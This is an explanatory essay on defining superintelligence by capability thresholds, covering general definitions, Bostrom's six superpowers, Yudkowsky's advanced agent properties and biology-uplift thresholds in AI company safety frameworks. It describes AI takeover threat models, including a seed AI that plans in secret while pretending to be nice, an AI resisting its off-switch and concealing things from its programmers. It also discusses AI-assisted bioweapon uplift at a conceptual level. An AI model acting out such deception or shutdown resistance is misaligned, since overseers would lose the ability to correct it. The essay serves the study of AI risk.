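# Defining Superintelligence by Capability Thresholds

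## General definitions of superintelligence and the move to lists of tasks

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is hypothetical AI that is far more capable than humans across nearly all domains. Writers usually place it above artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI of roughly human ability across most cognitive tasks. There are two competing kinds of definition, and the point at which an AI becomes superintelligent depends on the definition used. General definitions are based on overall intelligence or on performance across nearly all tasks. Task-list definitions are based on a short list of specific abilities, such as mastering biology, out-planning human opponents, surviving without people or escaping from the laboratory that built the AI. Each ability on the list needs a capability threshold, meaning a stated level at which an AI counts as dangerous or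 superintelligent.

The general definitions are older, and people turned to lists largely because of trouble with them.

### Good, Bostrom and the word "all"

The first well-known definition comes from the mathematician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass" even the cleverest person at "all the intellectual activities" of which people are capable. Good's argument depends on the word "all". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would surpass us at it and could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called this an intelligence explosion and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

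Good's definition, the most famous general one, covers all intellectual activities, but it already contains a one-item task list, because his argument for an intelligence explosion uses only the ability to design machines. If his reasoning holds, a machine that excelled at designing machines and was mediocre at everything else would set off the same explosion.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, relaxed the wording slightly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually" allows a few exceptions, and "of interest" excludes domains that people don't care about. Neither author gave a number for "far" or "greatly".

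*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom's book uses three different notions of intelligence: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks humans do, a quantity along a single dimension, and skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A superb planner might fail at many ordinary human tasks, so whether it is superintelligent would depend on which notion is used. The essayist Mike Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, goes further and objects that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts at all. If Brock is right, there is no scale on which one intelligence "greatly exceeds" another.

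A more careful general definition grades performance one domain at a time. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2016 encyclopedia entry *Superintelligent* uses five grades: subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman (better than all humans most of the time, and than most humans all of the time), strongly superhuman (better than all humans by a significant margin) and optimal. A superintelligence is strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. The definition includes "optimal" to cover games like tic-tac-toe, where perfect play is easy and cannot be improved on. Yudkowsky infers that no human should be able to predict the direction of a superintelligence's errors, or think of a plan that would serve its goals better than the plan it chose. A single mistake of either kind would be strong evidence against superintelligence, but good answers could not establish it, however many there were.

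### The Legg-Hutter score

The most exact general definition is mathematical. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some seventy definitions from other people before settling on one of their own. According to Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, intelligence is how well an agent can reach its goals across "a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into a formula:

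$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $\pi$ is the agent. It is a rule that takes the whole history so far (what the agent saw, what reward it got, what it did) and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and the next reward. Rewards are numbers from 0 to 1, and collecting them is the agent's goal. Almost any game, puzzle or test fits this form.
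- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could work out and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the total. Every extra bit of description halves it.
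- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1 in 1,024 and one with a 30-bit description about 1 in a billion. A perfect result in the 30-bit environment adds about as much to the score as an improvement of one millionth in the 10-bit one.

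Legg and Hutter apply the formula to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Its score is very low because chess is a single term in the sum, with a small weight, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing in other environments. They find that a crude learner scores higher. This learner keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations. 90% of the time it picks the action that looks best, and otherwise it acts at random. This ranking is right for a measure of generality but would be bad for a measure of danger, because a machine that was brilliant at designing pathogens and could do nothing else would also score near the bottom.

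The score has technical problems too. As Legg and Hutter acknowledge, $K$ can only be approximated, because no program can compute it exactly. The score can also depend heavily on the choice of reference computer. Switching computers changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, but $K$ appears in an exponent, so a shift of 20 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about a million. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows that the right choice of reference computer can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on a single environment of one's choosing. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while the score depends almost completely on the few at 100 bits or below.

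The formula places all agents on one continuum but doesn't specify the point at which an agent becomes superintelligent. Legg and Hutter also deliberately did not list the abilities an intelligent agent needs. They thought such a list would be very difficult to write, since it would depend on the tasks the agent meets, and preferred to treat intelligence as the effect of whatever abilities produce it. Task-list definitions, by contrast, specify what an agent must be able to do.

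### Google DeepMind's bar

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind group that includes Legg and Hutter, tries to set a threshold for superintelligence. It uses the Legg-Hutter score only as background, to justify treating intelligence as a continuum for which coarse labels are sufficient. The paper defines AGI as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Systems such as AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify as ASI because each is superhuman in only one domain.

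A bar set by human performance rises as technology improves, because people with better tools perform better. In the extreme case, humans could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and giving it the task. The DeepMind group deals with this by fixing the human baseline. Their ASI must reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology and cultural artifacts (such as textbooks) of 2010. It should also do the job in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

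If the group has 20,000 members, ten years of their work comes to 200,000 expert-years. A tenfold speed-up gives the machine one year to beat what 5,000 people would produce in forty-year careers, which works out to about 550 expert-years of work per day. "Tens of thousands" is a loose phrase, so the total could range from 100,000 expert-years with 10,000 experts to 900,000 with 90,000.

Expert-years are only a rough guide to difficulty, because the comparison is between results. Genewein and colleagues use the best result that a large, well-organized group could achieve, even if its best member would achieve it alone. The group would be hard to beat on a problem that splits into thousands of pieces, such as mapping every cell type in an animal. But 20,000 people may do little better than twenty if the problem depends on one idea, which makes the group easier for a machine to beat.

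Nobody will ever run this contest, because it would require assembling a large corporation's worth of specialists, denying them everything invented since 2010 and waiting a decade, all to settle a single task out of "virtually all". The group fairly describes the figures as giving its definition "a bit more flavor". They indicate roughly how high the threshold is, but would not help a judge decide whether a particular machine had met it.

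The same report considers a second definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system counts as ASI if it does virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. This definition is somewhat more elegant because it needs no hypothetical experts or fixed reference year. The report sets it aside for two reasons. First, it raises the bar, perhaps by a lot, because people may continue to improve an AI's results long after it surpasses any group working without AI. Second, the name could mislead, because even if people could add nothing to the AI's thinking, they would still be needed to direct it towards outputs that people find useful.

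| Whose bar | Compared with | On which tasks | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | any person, however clever | all intellectual activities | "far" |
| Bostrom | humans | virtually all domains of interest | "greatly" |
| Yudkowsky | all humans | every cognitive domain | a significant margin, or perfect play |
| Genewein and colleagues | tens of thousands of experts over ten years, with 2010 technology | virtually all tasks | reliably better, and about ten times faster |

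Two people can both predict "superintelligence by 2035" and mean machines thousands of expert-careers apart.

### Why people turned to lists

All four thresholds in the table depend on "all", "virtually all" or "every", which nobody can test because there is no inventory of human tasks to sample from. This problem became public with a claim about AGI, the lower milestone. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The company's president, Greg Brockman, pointed to a high score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that compares AI with human performance, but the benchmark's makers replied that they were not claiming Astra was AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh said that ARC-AGI-3 measures one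 part of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to new problems, and that the G in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, questioned OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", asking which humans it meant, and smarter at what, in which environments, under what conditions and with what tools.

A term that nobody can test is also easy to stretch. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a press report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The term had once triggered clauses in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has dismissed it as an "irrelevant marketing term". *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) notes that AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google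 and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that language models had already reached AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Their argument was about generality, which Musser points out is separate from level of ability. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'* suggests that the meaning of "superintelligence" may be stretching too.

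Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI risk and edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, wrote in January 2026 that "AGI" "practically begs to be watered down". Some commentators had just said that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition, systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cotra disagreed, since the model could not yet manage a profitable vending machine, but saw little value in arguing about it. In Cotra's view, people lose interest when they read phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all", and they interpret them in very different ways. Cotra proposed using a concrete milestone instead, self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machinery that could keep running and copying themselves if all humans died. Cotra suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would think it crazy to expect self-sufficient AI soon, so using the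 concrete milestone reveals a disagreement that the vague term had hidden.

The last reason for using lists is that a general definition can exclude a machine with the kind of power people worry about. *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* imagines a machine that far surpasses every human at everything except cooking fine cuisine. This machine fails Good's definition, but it could still cure cancer or conquer the earth. Surpassing us at everything is therefore sufficient for that kind of power, but not necessary. The essay's criterion is instead whether an AI can outwit us when its goals conflict with ours. A virus and an airport train that carries you to the wrong terminal both achieve their purposes against your will, but neither outwits anyone, because neither pursues a complicated goal in a complicated world.

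Bostrom's "virtually all" allows an exception for cooking, but we could also remove music, then humour, then law, then most of science, checking at each step whether the machine is still dangerous. At some point it would stop being dangerous, and a list should name the abilities it had just before that point.

The choice of definition also depends on its purpose. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review that gathers 101 definitions of 69 terms, distinguishes three purposes: building the technology, studying its effects and regulating it. Researchers who want to build a general mind have good reason to define generality. The review finds that definitions based on capability or effect on society usually work better for regulators, and it groups definitions based on critical capabilities under the heading of risk.

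### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom's book gives a list of abilities as well as the general definition. In Chapter 6, he identifies the abilities that would matter most to an AI that wanted to take control of the world, and calls them cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 reading-group summary, lists each one and what it would be used for.

| Superpower | What the AI would use it for |
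|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | raising its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do |
| Hacking | stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | earning money to pay for the takeover |

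An ability counts as "super" only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of global civilization. An AI with the hacking superpower, for example, would out-hack every government, company and criminal on earth combined. This standard covers far fewer fields than DeepMind's, six rather than virtually all, but it sets a higher level of performance because the AI must outperform the rest of the world combined rather than some tens of thousands of people.

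Bostrom suggests that having one of the six superpowers may lead to the others, since an AI strong in AI research could use that skill to give itself social skills it lacked. In the chapter's takeover story, researchers build a seed AI that helps to improve itself. The AI becomes the main source of its own improvement and acquires whatever superpowers it lacks. It then plans in secret while pretending to be nice, and later acts openly.

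The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the chapter's underlying idea that a large gain in intelligence brings a large gain in power. Bostrom had cited humans, whose modest increase in brain size and complexity came with a spectacular rise in power. Davis answered that a much larger increase before humans appeared had brought no such rise. An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but no dominion over mice, and a supercomputer might stand in the same relation to us. This is a good objection to inferring danger from a general definition of superintelligence. It is weaker against the list, because the items are themselves forms of power. If an AI can out-hack the rest of civilization, it matters little how its overall intelligence compares with ours, and Davis's objection becomes a doubt about whether any AI will reach that level.

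### Yudkowsky's advanced agent properties

Yudkowsky's list is longer and has a different purpose. *Advanced agent properties*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site Yudkowsky wrote for, lists properties that could make an AI powerful enough that special safety methods become relevant and the AI can be decisive in the large-scale course of events. Because an AI could become this powerful in several ways, the entry gives no neat necessary-and-sufficient definition. It tries to match each cognitive threshold with the real-world abilities that follow from it and the safety problem those abilities raise.

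The entry's worked example is the off-switch. An AI will not resist being switched off unless it knows that it is a computer, that it has an off-switch, and that its goals are less likely to come about once it is off. The entry calls this big-picture strategic awareness. The AI must also reason backwards from goals to actions across many subjects, which the entry calls cross-domain consequentialism. Engineers have an off-switch problem only once the AI has both. A shorter entry, *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), states the general rule that "sufficiently advanced" means smart enough for the particular difficulty under discussion.

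Some properties on the list have absolute thresholds, which do not depend on where humans stand:

- choosing actions by their expected consequences
- big-picture strategic awareness
- modelling the minds of other agents, which could lead an AI to foresee interference from its programmers and conceal things from them
- large gains in ability beyond the domains in which people trained and checked the system
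- general intelligence, self-improvement and programming skill, each a route to abilities the AI did not start with
- "pivotal material capabilities", for which the examples are quickly self-replicating infrastructure, strong mastery of biology and molecular nanotechnology (machinery built atom by atom)

Other thresholds are relative to people. An AI is "cognitively uncontainable" in a domain when it can do things in that domain that we did not think of. In the strong form, we might not recognize its solution even if we saw it beforehand, just as an eleventh-century reader would not understand the blueprint for an air conditioner. The relative properties also include psychological modelling good enough to manipulate people, gains in ability too fast for people to respond to, strongly superhuman skill in a psychological or material field, and estimates and plans in which no human can find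 a predictable flaw. General superintelligence comes near the end of the list and implies all the other properties.

The entry on material capabilities shows most clearly how far the list is from a general definition. Yudkowsky describes an AI that can predict how proteins fold, reverse the process to design new proteins, and solve the engineering problems needed to get from there to nanotechnology. He says such an AI has potentially pivotal capabilities "regardless of its other cognitive performance levels". AlphaFold has since achieved the first of these steps. It is clearly not superintelligent under DeepMind's definition, but Yudkowsky's list places it partway toward dangerous capabilities. Neither classification is wrong, but only the list identifies specific capabilities that a biosecurity official could monitor.

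A reader commenting on the entry thought that Yudkowsky wavered between extremely powerful agents and a world where AI is better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, and that most of the key difficulties lay in the second case. A general definition of superintelligence leaves that case out. A list of tasks can describe it, but only if the list's levels are set low enough to apply to such AI.

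### The parts of a task-list definition

Two of Yudkowsky's illustrations are fully stated, in that each specifies an ability, how well the AI must perform, and what resources it has. A strongly superhuman AI might "eat the stock market in a month starting from $1000", or defeat the world's combined armed forces if it had a protein synthesizer and a 72-hour head start. "Strong mastery of biology", from the same entry, specifies an ability but little about the required performance or the resources available.

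The ability is the part that is easiest to write down and to define too broadly. "Biology", for example, covers both naming beetles and designing viruses. Bostrom pairs each ability with what the AI would use it for, which helps show which part of the field matters.

The level can be absolute, such as a working nanofactory, or relative to a median person, an expert, a large team or everyone else combined. Relative levels change as people get better tools, which is why the DeepMind group fixed its expert baseline at 2010. Absolute levels can also become outdated. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* cites the American export controls of the 1990s, which defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed number of operations per second. As ordinary computers got faster, officials had to update the figure six times within a decade, and the rule still became less effective.

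Conditions cover the tools, time and money an AI has and the opposition it faces. For most practical purposes, an AI that can design a drug with a laboratory has a different ability from one that can do it through a chat window. Opposition is the condition that definitions most often omit. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, one participant worried about an AI that did nothing but trade and came to own a large share of the world's wealth. Another replied that people would shut the stock markets before they tolerated that. Their disagreement was about how people would respond, since both accepted the AI's skill at trading. Cotra's milestone adds another kind of condition, deployment. An AI might have all the skill needed to run power plants and chip factories and still not be self-sufficient, because nobody has put it in charge of them.

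A definition that lists several items needs a rule for combining them. Yudkowsky's off-switch problem arises when two properties are present together. Bostrom's superpowers come closer to a rule that any one is enough, since one may produce the rest. Authors often don't state the rule. One reader of the Arbital entry asked whether an AI must meet both of the entry's opening criteria or just one, and guessed that either should be enough. Definitions of this kind have begun to appear in bills, and a court might have to settle the same question.

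Finally, an item on a list may be a sufficient condition, a necessary condition or only a sign, and this determines what one may conclude when an AI passes or fails it. Good's definition is sufficient, since anything that meets it is powerful enough to worry about, but a machine that falls short of it may also be powerful enough. Yudkowsky likewise says that superintelligence in general is usually sufficient and rarely necessary for most safety problems. Self-sufficiency is necessary in a scenario where an AI kills every human, because an AI that did so before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. Cotra adds that self-sufficiency need not come first in every takeover, because an AI could hold power while people still did its physical work. A high ARC-AGI-3 score is only a sign of adaptability. Someone who treats a sufficient item as necessary will relax too early when an AI fails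 it, and so miss a danger. Someone who treats a sign as sufficient will raise a false alarm.

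## The biology threshold

Yudkowsky's list of dangerous abilities includes mastery of biology, and the safety rules of the large AI companies also contain biology thresholds. The companies' thresholds are based on uplift, which here means how much an AI raises a person's chance of making a biological weapon, compared with the other tools available. The person supplies the motive and the money and does the physical work. Definitions of superintelligence are based instead on the AI's own mastery, meaning whether it could design working organisms or molecular machinery that nobody has made before, and gain a material advantage from them.

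Those definitions include mastery because an AI working against people would need a way to act on the physical world. Cells already contain machinery that copies itself and builds what its DNA encodes, so an AI good enough at design could get new machinery without first building a factory. Molecular nanotechnology would go further. Yudkowsky singles it out because its parts would move very quickly and its building blocks, atoms, are perfectly made and available without limit. Ordinary self-replicating factories might give the same advantage, but more slowly.

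Uplift requires much less of the AI. A model that could not design an organism might still help a would-be attacker understand why an experiment had failed. Uplift is also easier to measure, because testers can give the same task to people with and without the AI and compare success rates:

$$U = \frac{p_{\text{with AI}}}{p_{\text{with other tools}}}$$

If $U$ is 2, the AI doubles the chance of success. The ratio alone doesn't measure the danger, since doubling a one-in-a-million chance matters less than doubling a one-in-ten chance.

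### The levels in company rules

Three companies publish biological thresholds with two levels each: OpenAI in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Anthropic in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), and Google in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). The wording below comes from these versions. All three group biological weapons with chemical ones, and Google adds radiological and nuclear weapons.

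| Company and level | Who gets the help | What the AI makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | creating "known biological or chemical threats" | unlimited use of the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | an expert, or nobody | developing "a highly dangerous novel threat vector"; or the AI, connected to equipment, makes a regulated or novel biological threat "without human intervention" | not stated |
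| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | creating or obtaining, and deploying, weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | a well-resourced team | designing and deploying a new weapon without recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | the best AI models of 2023 |
| Google, tracked level | actors with low to medium resources | attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm" | no generative AI |
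| Google, critical level | actors with low to medium resources | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | no generative AI |

OpenAI may change its wording. In August 2026, the company announced that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The immediate cause was hacking ability, however, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum*, published on October 30, 2026, still has a "Biological and Chemical" category.

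At OpenAI and Anthropic, the lower level covers AI that could help novices make known weapons, and the higher level covers AI that could help experts make new ones. Novices need knowledge that specialists already have, such as which method to use and what to do when it fails, while experts need answers that nobody has yet. Testers can therefore use questions with known answers to check for the lower level, but for the higher level they need evidence that the AI can make discoveries.

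Help for novices could greatly increase the number of possible attackers, since millions of people have a science degree, though these attackers would be using agents that doctors have studied. Far fewer people could use help meant for experts, but OpenAI warns that a new agent as severe as the worst known ones could kill millions, with few defences available. The company requires safeguards before it releases a High model. It would stop developing a Critical model until it had determined which safeguards would be adequate.

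The second route to OpenAI's Critical level involves no human helper, so it is the closest to the mastery threshold. It is still easier to meet than Yudkowsky's threshold, because the AI could qualify by making a known biological agent with equipment that someone else had set up, and it would not need any purpose of its own.

Anthropic revised its higher level in the same direction in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier description covered assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", whereas the new one requires the model to substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it looks like a stricter requirement. A model that made an expert team much faster without replacing its scarcest member might meet the old description but not the new one.

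Google's two levels concern the same people and differ only in how much harm could follow. "Expected harm" is the chance of an attack multiplied by its damage, so a model could cross the critical level by helping many people slightly or a few people a lot. Google has no separate level for a model useful only to well-funded experts.

The last column of the table matters because the choice of baseline affects how large an increase testers find. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2021, and each of three successive models doubles it, to 2%, 4% and 8%. Testers who compare each model with the one before will find a doubling every time, but comparing the third model with the 2021 tools shows an eightfold increase. A company that used the moving baseline could approve every model without noticing the total increase.

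### Expert questions

Written test results are the easiest evidence to collect. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, with text and images, about practical problems in virology laboratories. When the test was published in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Expert virologists averaged about half that, with internet access and questions matched to their specialities.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives that model a score of about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested a version with the biological classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous exchanges) switched off, and left out questions that the model refused to answer. The score therefore indicates what the model knows, and a member of the public using the released version would get less help.

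Scores have not risen uniformly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test and slightly higher on a test about human pathogens, but lower on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialized knowledge. SecureBio found no distinct jump in capability.

A model that scores nearly three times as high as the experts has clearly passed any reasonable bar for knowledge, but the experts can also do laboratory work that someone who had only read their answers could not. Some of their skills are hard to put in writing, such as noticing that cells look unhealthy or handling a sample without contaminating it. The written test covers some of this through pictures and troubleshooting questions, but it can't measure whether a beginner would describe the problem correctly, ask about it at the right moment and carry out the advice.

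### The May 2025 decision

Anthropic had to decide how to act on evidence of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In one of its trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using the model scored 63% on average, and those using only the internet scored 25%, an uplift of about 2.5 times. The trial scored only the written plans, and nobody tried to carry one out.

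The policy in force at the time required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make such weapons. Anthropic announced that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed this threshold. It activated the protections because, unlike with every earlier model, it could not clearly rule this out. The protections included classifiers against weapons-related requests and stronger security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The July 2026 policy commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving these protections. Its description of them also includes access controls that exempt trusted users from the classifiers, payments to outsiders who find weaknesses, and monitoring for new ways around the safeguards.

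In effect, the company shifted the burden of proof. It accepted the risk of a false alarm, in which people with legitimate questions about biology run into a filter, to reduce the risk of missing a real danger. That seems right, because a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. But it makes the activation of ASL-3 poor evidence that the threshold had been crossed, and people who cite it as proof that AI could already help novices build weapons are claiming more than Anthropic did.

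### Novices in a real laboratory

A trial run between June and August 2025 shows how hard the question is to settle. The research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together stood in for the work of producing a virus. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

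Only 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (about five). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 6% of the time, so even this result falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

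Because so few people finished, the trial provides little evidence about whether AI has a large effect on completing the whole sequence. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have failed to detect it more than half the time. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have modestly reduced success or more than doubled it.

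Researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio reported in early 2026 that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The models alone often outperformed the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities. Together, the trials support a large uplift in answering questions and planning, but a small or uncertain one in hands-on lab work.

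All of this evidence is about models from 2025. The virology score has risen by about 17 points since o3, and later models may be better at guiding a beginner, so the laboratory result is no reassurance about the models of late 2026. A company that releases a model every few months will usually have to decide whether each one has crossed the threshold before a proper laboratory trial of it has finished. Anyone designing such a trial must decide who counts as a novice, which tasks represent the threat and how large a gain would matter. Two careful teams could make different choices and so disagree about whether the same model had crossed the threshold.

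Some newer tests replace the laboratory with a simulation. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one by Sequitur Research in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its results. Such a test is quicker than a trial with people and is relevant to OpenAI's Critical level, where the AI works alone. But a simulated experiment can go wrong only in the ways its programmers thought to include.

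### Protein design and the AI's own mastery

Demonstrating mastery requires different evidence, because designing new biology means making things that work and that nobody has made before. The best recent evidence about a general-purpose model comes from protein design. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 24, 2026) that its models could design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code.

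According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本*, 2026), GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins in the first round of experiments and designed small proteins to attach to them. Specialized models then supplied the sequences of amino acids that fold into each shape and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets, with at least one success for every target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized protein-design model, reported a 19% success rate, but the comparison is loose because the targets and test conditions differed.

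The second round was easier because the model was changing proteins that already worked. It redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins, and 128 of the 182 new sequences bound (70%). Of 272 redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 could still bind (66%). On MotifBench, a computer test of building proteins around specified features, 43.7% of an unreleased OpenAI model's designs met the requirements, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. According to 凤凰网, the computer result has not yet been confirmed in the laboratory.

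A hit rate of 10.9% is useful because a laboratory can test many designs. If each design has an independent 10.9% chance of working, testing 20 gives a 90% chance of finding at least one that works. At a 19% hit rate, the laboratory would need to test 11 for the same chance. For a single protein, the difference between the general model and the specialized one is therefore about nine designs to test.

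It is much less useful for anything with many parts. Suppose that a molecular machine needs ten new proteins and each design again has a 10.9% chance of working. The chance that all ten work on the first attempt is $0.109^{10}$, or about one in four billion. Engineers could make the problem manageable by testing each part separately and keeping the ones that worked, but the parts must then also work together. An organism has to coordinate hundreds or thousands of proteins while it feeds, repairs and copies itself. Binding is one property of one molecule, so these results place GPT-6.2 far below mastery in Yudkowsky's sense. They do show a general-purpose model making progress toward it, which only specialized models had done before.

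### How much time experiments take

An AI might think a thousand times faster than a biologist, but it can't make cells divide a thousand times faster. This is the main objection to the idea that an AI could master biology suddenly. A simple model shows how much it matters. If a project takes $n$ rounds of work, each with thinking time $t$ and experiment time $e$, its total length is

$$T = n(t + e)$$

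Suppose a project takes ten rounds, each with two weeks of thinking and six weeks of experiments, or 80 weeks in total. An AI that thinks instantly would cut this to 60 weeks, which helps but isn't transformative. If the AI also chose its experiments so well that it needed only three rounds, the project would take 18 weeks. So the disagreement is mostly about the number of rounds, $n$, and how far good reasoning can replace trial and error.

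There are reasons to expect some reduction. A laboratory can test many ideas in one round, as it did with the 322 protein designs. Better predictions can also make some experiments unnecessary. AlphaFold, for example, lets biologists look up a protein's probable shape instead of spending months measuring it. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had collected over decades. An AI would have much less to reason from where no such collection exists, such as on how a wholly new organism would behave in the wild, and would probably need more rounds.

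OpenAI has begun to test this directly. Turner describes Bio-Probe, in which a model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment will support it. The answers come from 21 unpublished results by seven academics, so the model cannot have read them. A high score would suggest that the model could spare researchers some failed experiments. But the sample is small enough that random guessing would get 15 or more of 21 yes-or-no results right about one time in 25. In a companion test, EUREKA-Bench, models propose new methods of predicting things such as protein stability and receive separate grades for accuracy and novelty.

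The bottleneck therefore limits how fast an AI could gain an advantage through biology, but not how large that advantage could become. It would also give people time to notice, if someone were monitoring the laboratories. It offers less protection against uplift, because a person following a known method needs fewer rounds of experiments than someone inventing a new one.

A usable mastery threshold would define "strong mastery of biology" more precisely. It could require an AI to build a new organism with a specified function, using a specified laboratory and no more than three rounds of experiments. An AI that met this standard would have shown design skill and good judgement about experiments, and a panel of biologists could decide whether it had passed.

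### Specialized models

RFdiffusion outperformed GPT-6.2 at the task in the first protein experiment, but it cannot hold a conversation, run a business or write a legal brief. A successor with the same limits might pass even a strict mastery test. Like AlphaFold, it would still be too narrow for any general definition of superintelligence, so passing the biology threshold is not enough to make a system superintelligent.

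A specialized biology model could still be dangerous in human hands, which is a question of uplift. Company frameworks would not cover such a model if a university released it, because each company applies its framework only to its own models. The boundary between specialized and general models is also becoming less clear. GPT-6.2's designs reached the laboratory only after specialized models had supplied their sequences. It therefore makes sense to test the general model together with every program it can call on.

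The specialized program has no reason to use its skill. It designs the protein its operator requests and has no information about what the protein is for or who might object. An AI seeking an advantage over people would have to choose a target, arrange for someone to do the laboratory work, and expect others to try to stop it. Mastery of biology doesn't provide those abilities, so a definition that includes the biology threshold because of takeover risk also needs a threshold for planning against opponents.

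## The strategy threshold

Strategic ability is skill at reaching distant goals while other intelligent agents try to stop you. It is one of Bostrom's six superpowers, under the name "strategizing". It differs from ordinary planning, such as planning a bridge years ahead, because opponents can study the plan and look for weaknesses.

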